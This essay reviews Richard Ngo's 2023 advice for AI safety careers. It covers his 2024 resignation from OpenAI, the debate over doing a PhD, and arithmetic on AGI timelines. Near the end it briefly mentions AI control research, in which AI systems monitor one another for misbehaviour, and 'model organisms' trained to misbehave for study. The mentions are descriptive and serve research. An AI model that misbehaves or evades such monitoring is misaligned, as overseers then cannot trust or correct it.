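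A detailed bill can also leave the hardest part undone. Limiting how fast capabilities grow requires a way to measure that growth, and the SAFE AI Act would leave an agency to work one out, much as Akash expected. Measuring the effective use of computing power was on Ngo's list in 2023, and the agency would need the kind of expert he wanted people to become.

### Ngo's resignation from OpenAI

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote that labs often accept well-prepared proposals, so he had seen more of how a lab works than most of his readers could. But he gave no example of a proposal that a lab had adopted. He resigned from OpenAI in November 2024.

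Ngo told colleagues that there was "no single main driver" of his decision to leave, in a message quoted by DatacenterDynamics. He said he had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He didn't say which events he meant. The period barely included the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

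Ngo had worked for three years under Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness. Brundage had left a few weeks earlier, and The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team. Ngo told colleagues that this made it a natural time to leave too. He also wanted to develop his ideas more publicly and with a wider range of collaborators.

Ngo wrote that OpenAI seemed well on track to make AGI, but that he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to help make AGI "go well" in a robustly positive way. He said this was partly because planning for the future is difficult, and partly because the scale of AGI can amplify people's biases and tribalism, including his own. But Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* noted that he also said he had really enjoyed his time there.

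Others who left that year were blunter. Leike, who had worked with Ngo at DeepMind and later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, said on resigning that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Kokotajlo, who had disagreed with Ngo about personal fit in 2021, joined OpenAI the following year and quit in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained, and that they seemed to be individually giving up. Ngo did not say in his message that he had given up.

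The resignation does not refute Ngo's claim about labs, because he had limited it to proposals that don't strongly conflict with building more capable models, and he did not say that OpenAI had rejected any of his own proposals. A lab could accept every such proposal from its staff and still refuse the ones that matter most because they do strongly conflict with that goal. A similar worry came up about Anthropic in 2026, when a draft AI bill it had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought business interests had won out over safety.

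Departures also make Ngo's method harder to use. He told people to bring a lab the name of someone who had agreed to lead the effort, and a lab that has lost half of its safety staff has fewer people to ask. A newcomer considering lab governance would want to know who at the lab would back a proposal and whether those people are likely to stay.

Ngo was not immediately looking for another job. He planned to spend the next few months on mostly independent research in governance and theoretical alignment, then see where things went. He was still working independently in April 2026, when Hsu interviewed him for Manifold in *Dreamers and Doomers*.

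## PhDs and independent research, 2024 to 2026

Ngo's single sentence on PhDs left open whether a beginner should do one. Others debated this within a year or so, though not in reply to him. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes a detailed case in favour. The post mostly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and now runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that develops new approaches to alignment research.

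### Learning to judge research ideas

Gleave's argument applies only to people who want to become research leads. He thinks a PhD is not the best preparation for most other roles. For example, someone who wants to be very good at running experiments will learn faster as a research engineer on a strong team.

Future research leads mainly have to learn which ideas are worth pursuing, and they learn this from feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see straight away that it will lead nowhere. A student who brings the supervisor a new idea every week gets feedback on about 50 ideas a year, instead of the two they could test themselves. Gleave advises students to try to predict what their supervisor, other professors and senior students will say about an idea, and why. Students will eventually disagree with their supervisor, which Gleave takes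 as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

People working alone usually lack this. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that occasional comments on a document are not enough. Like Ngo, he makes a partial exception for research with fast feedback, such as mechanistic interpretability. Research engineers have colleagues, but they mostly carry out other people's ideas and get little practice with their own. He still thinks a year or two of engineering can be a good start if the engineer is willing to take a large pay cut afterwards.

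Gleave also thinks the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another. He would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. Someone with offers should therefore ask how good each supervisor is as a researcher and mentor, how much they care about AI safety, and how much freedom they give students. Ngo's 2023 condition concerns only the supervisor's interest in safety.

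The quality of supervision caused the sharpest dispute in the comments. One commenter thought many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a supervisor who didn't do clear and honest work. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but thought a PhD under one would still have some value, because students would learn to compare their results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often found these practices missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor had a close mentor.

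Another commenter said the people they knew avoided PhDs for personal reasons as well as timelines. They said PhDs are often depressing and badly paid, places at the top universities are hard to get, and they were "fairly committed to not being depressed". Gleave, who had enjoyed his own PhD, replied that many of the drawbacks come with learning to lead research anywhere. He suggested trying some research at a university first and talking to current students. He agreed that the pay is low, but said the position is very secure and he had lived comfortably with the help of some savings. He didn't address the competition for places.

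Commenters also disagreed about where most alignment researchers would train. One thought only academia could produce many good researchers over the next few years, but worried that willing supervisors were leaving for industry. Another offered to bet that AI labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities. A third had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentoring. They now got regular guidance from a manager, but warned that their case was unusual. Even if labs train people well, they may not have room for many beginners, so a reader without an offer can't rely on that route.

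### The case against

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is a later post by someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. It refers readers to Gleave for the opposing view and doesn't mention Ngo.

The writer mainly complains that most academic papers have no effect on the world. People inside AI companies hear which safety problems are urgent and can apply their own solutions. Academics often have to guess what matters, and many think first about whether a project will produce a popular paper. The writer grants that this is less of a problem for fundamental research, which nobody expects to use immediately.

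PhD students also lack computing power and full access to the most advanced models. When a commenter asked how much this mattered, the writer called it a medium-sized problem. Students can show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with more resources has to like it enough to try it on a large one. Interpretability, benchmarks and theory are less affected, but the writer still regularly dropped ideas because they seemed to need too much computing power.

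The post is also pessimistic about feedback, because projects last months or years and students may see their supervisor only once a week. Gleave considers weekly feedback one of the main advantages of a PhD, and a weekly meeting is more than his minimum. The two posts differ mostly in what they assume about the supervisor. An hour with someone who knows the subject can save a student months, but the more pessimistic post warns that many supervisors aren't experts in their students' areas.

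Despite its title, the post gives several good reasons to do a PhD. Students who can explore their own ideas learn to judge them, as Gleave says. Some people also can't get a job in AI safety, or need several years of stable employment for a visa. The writer also argues that a safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a university might give the PhD place to someone who doesn't. Taking an average PhD place could therefore add more to the field than taking a better job that someone else would have done almost as well.

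A commenter replied that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD position if they can get one, because it is the easiest way for people without a doctorate to get research funding. The commenter was also advertising a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, so they had an interest in promoting PhDs.

### Training or selection

Gleave observes that most research leads at AI labs seem to have PhDs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* cites two exceptions, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. These examples prove that the degree isn't necessary, but they are little evidence of whether it helps an ordinary beginner.

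The prevalence of PhDs among research leads is also weak evidence. Universities admit people who already look promising, and for years DeepMind wanted its research scientists to have the degree. Even if people with PhDs are much more likely to become research leads, the training could account for all of the difference or none of it. Gleave acknowledged this problem in the comments, saying he had seen plenty of people turn out well under poor supervisors, but that the admissions process might explain much of their success.

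His remark about baselines and confidence intervals is better evidence that PhDs train students, because students are unlikely to arrive with these habits. But a good manager could teach them in much less than five years. Judging research ideas is the skill that would justify the full length, but accounts of how well PhDs develop it conflict. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Gleave's experience was much better, perhaps because he had almost complete control over his time.

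A proper test would involve randomly assigning people who were undecided about a PhD offer to accept or refuse it, then comparing their work ten years later, which would be too late to help anyone choosing now.

### Five-year PhDs and forecasts of AGI

Becoming a research lead takes about five years. Gleave thinks this seems a poor use of time to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but a much better one to someone who expects it in ten.

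A commenter pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive within ten years must also allow for its arriving next year, rather than assume it will take about ten. Another commenter answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every future. If a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long could still be better. The same commenter opposed PhDs that don't directly contribute to alignment, which is close to Ngo's position, but thought timelines were a bad reason to oppose them.

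In a simple model of this trade-off, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, so the chance that it hasn't arrived halves every *h* years. If human research is useful only until AGI arrives, and a five-year PhD produces nothing useful itself, the PhD is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of each later year of research by at least 2^(5/*h*). This factor is 1.4 for a half-life of ten years, 2 for five years and 5.7 for two years. Tripling the value of each later year would be enough for any half-life longer than about 3.2 years.

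The forecasts from November 2026 differ widely. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reported a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published.

A student who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2023 would finish in autumn 2028, and one who begins in autumn 2027 would finish in autumn 2032. Legg estimates that minimal AGI will probably arrive before the earlier student graduates and before the later student's first winter ends. Erdil's median date for full automation is 12 years after the earlier student graduates and 8 years after the later one does. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, when the later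 student would be in the second year.

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because minimal AGI might arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040. Students need to know when human safety research will stop being useful, and neither forecast gives that date.

If 2040 is the median for that too, the half-life in autumn 2027 is 13 years, and the later student's PhD has to make subsequent research about 1.3 times as valuable. If there is also a 65% chance that human research becomes useless at the end of 2027, and the 13-year half-life applies only to the other 35%, the required improvement is still about 1.3 times. This is because almost all the useful years are in the slow case. In the fast case, the student would give up only a few months of useful work by doing the PhD.

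This supports the claim in the title of Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023). But the calculation treats every month as equally valuable. If the last few months before AGI were worth ten ordinary years, whenever AGI arrived, the PhD would have to make later work slightly more than twice as valuable.

Lawsen also gives reasons why timelines could matter. Short timelines are more likely if current methods are enough to reach AGI, and it is harder for academics than for lab staff to work on the best current models. If current methods do lead to AGI soon, PhD students would have less time and their research would be less relevant. He thinks it looks like a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into the work.

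Few students have to commit to all five years at once. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people hoping to start in autumn 2025, recommends applying partly because it takes fairly little effort and a student can leave if something better turns up. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student says it was easier to quit because they had decided beforehand to reconsider later. Ngo left after one year and thought he had already gained much of the benefit. But if Gleave is right that learning to judge ideas takes about five years, students who leave early will have to learn the rest elsewhere. The student who started in 2023 has less than two years left, and should compare only those years with the best available job.

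Ngo no longer puts much weight on a date for AGI. In the interview Hsu released on 9 April 2026, he called timelines to AGI ill-defined because nobody knows exactly which milestone to measure. He expected the length of the tasks AI can handle to keep rising gradually over the next 10 or 15 years. He said that making AI reliable on its own, for instance when clever people are trying to cheat it, seemed to be taking longer than people had thought. If 10 or 15 years remain, a five-year degree leaves 5 to 10 years afterwards. That makes his condition on supervisors somewhat less important than the words "timelines short enough" suggested, though Ngo hasn't drawn that conclusion himself.

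### When AI writes the code

In 2023 Ngo considered coding a much more important prerequisite for alignment research than advanced mathematics. Since then, AI has taken over much of the coding. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

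A beginner in 2026 therefore needs less practice implementing known algorithms. They still need to notice when an agent has written an experiment that doesn't test what they meant to test, and they probably can't do so without being able to read code. Ngo's advice to replicate papers may still hold for this reason, although students will learn very little from a replication that an agent carries out alone.

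Gleave says strong engineering lets researchers try more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results. His account suggests that if agents let almost everyone try ideas quickly, people who can choose good ideas should have a bigger advantage. That would strengthen the case for a PhD.

But AI is improving at this as well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

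Gleave says PhDs are excellent at teaching students to predict whether a project will work, but do very little to help them judge whether its success would matter for safety. The AI progress that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, in choosing experiments within a given task, is closest to what a PhD teaches best. A student starting in 2027 therefore has more reason than one starting in 2023 to spend time with people who argue about which safety problems are important, whether or not those people work at a university.

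The same progress could make independent research easier. Gleave objects that people working alone have nobody to reject a bad idea in its first week. A model that chooses experiments better than experts could help catch those ideas early. Gleave also thinks isolation is bad for motivation, and a model may not help much with that.

### Ngo as an independent researcher

Ngo told Manifold that he would ideally stay independent indefinitely. He described his research as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what intelligent agents are and how they reason and choose. He treats a single mind as a group of subagents with different goals. For example, a person who stays up late instead of going to bed has a conflict between subagents. He thinks standard game theory can't describe this well because it has no good way to handle changing goals or the commitments that hold subagents together.

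Ngo hopes the theory will also apply to AI. Political opponents sometimes adopt opposite positions simply because they are in conflict. He sees a loose analogy with a reported effect in which training a language model towards one set of values makes it easier to bring out the opposite set. He works mostly on theory, but hopes to give people who study the insides of neural networks a better idea of what to look for.

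This is the kind of conceptual work he told junior researchers not to plan on. His 2023 rule gave more freedom to senior researchers whose intuitions come from hands-on work, and he had spent two years as an engineer at DeepMind. That experience doesn't guarantee that his ideas are right, but the analogy with political conflict could lead to an experiment in which someone trains models towards various values and measures how easily the opposite ones appear.

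Ngo's reason for working alone also doesn't appear in his advice to beginners. He told Hsu that tenured professors can in theory study whatever they like, yet they all continue with what they did before tenure. He wanted to protect himself from that pressure and "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" that they led to publishable ones. He considered this protection his main advantage, since other researchers know more than he does about machine learning theory or economics.

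Ngo suggested that professors conform because they have PhD students who will need jobs. Hsu, a physics professor with no PhD students at the time, thought it mattered more that universities tend to give tenure to people who are already somewhat conformist, and that professors with tenure still want pay rises and invitations to speak at conferences. He added that most top computer science departments once refused to hire people who worked on neural networks. Hsu's explanation is worse for PhD students than Ngo's, because it means the pressure to conform starts long before tenure.

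### Academic research and the advice of 2023

Later in the interview, Ngo said he thought most people doing safety research in a more academic style were "not going to get very far". In his view, academic papers make it hard to explain what problem the researcher is really worried about. They also require a clean formal framework, even if it is the wrong one, whereas he thinks researchers need to start with vague concepts and gradually make them precise. He cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he had already called overrated in 2023, as an early example.

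This doesn't directly contradict his advice to learn in a professor's lab. He was criticising a style of research, and some of his examples came from AI companies. A student could learn to run good experiments from a professor and later do work that no conference would accept. But the training and the style are hard to separate. Gleave thinks it helps that the pressure to publish teaches students to write conference papers, because other machine learning researchers will then notice safety work. Ngo thinks the same papers leave out what matters most. Gleave's view is more convincing for problems that researchers can already state precisely, such as whether a monitor catches a model's bad behaviour, and Ngo's is more convincing where researchers don't yet agree on the concepts.

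Ngo had changed his mind more clearly about scalable oversight. In 2023 he considered it one of the three most promising kinds of alignment research. In 2026 he said much of the work on it at labs was "not very principled". In particular, he found it hard to see how OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which tests whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, would have led to much progress even if it had succeeded. A newcomer who joined a lab to work on scalable oversight because of his 2023 advice might therefore get different advice from him now. He still considered scalable oversight perhaps more directly useful than the most fundamental research.

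Ngo also no longer described alignment and governance as two separate careers. He told Manifold that they form a spectrum. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are at one end, because their goal is to understand intelligence itself. Next come scalable oversight and AI control, in which AI systems monitor one another for misbehaviour. Further along are evaluations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Ngo considers the aims of this technical work mostly political, because it can persuade officials, the public or company leaders to act. Monitoring chips and data centres is at the governance end.

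On this view, a beginner who learns to build evaluations doesn't have to choose between the two fields immediately. But they need to know whom the evaluation should persuade, which a machine learning PhD is unlikely to teach. Ngo's work is hard to place on the spectrum, because he puts it in agent foundations but borrows ideas from sociology and politics that are also relevant to governance.

Ngo's newer remarks about careers are scattered. He told Manifold that he had just written a post explaining why people go to university, largely as induction into a set of values, but that post concerns undergraduate degrees. In recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that a shortage of talent is a far bigger obstacle for AI safety than a shortage of money, and that "you can't buy talent". Funders find it hard to tell who will do good research, or even to recognise good research afterwards.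 He also worried that effective altruism might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and he objected to judging student groups by how many members they place in jobs.

In the interview, Ngo said people often react to AI risk by trying to pass the problem on to someone more competent, and that he had done the same. He had once written papers hoping such a person would read them and act. The field had since persuaded some of the world's most influential AI researchers to take the danger seriously, but Ngo thought this had not been enough. He now preferred to work on the problem directly and to look for people who would become curious about a research direction and pursue it themselves.
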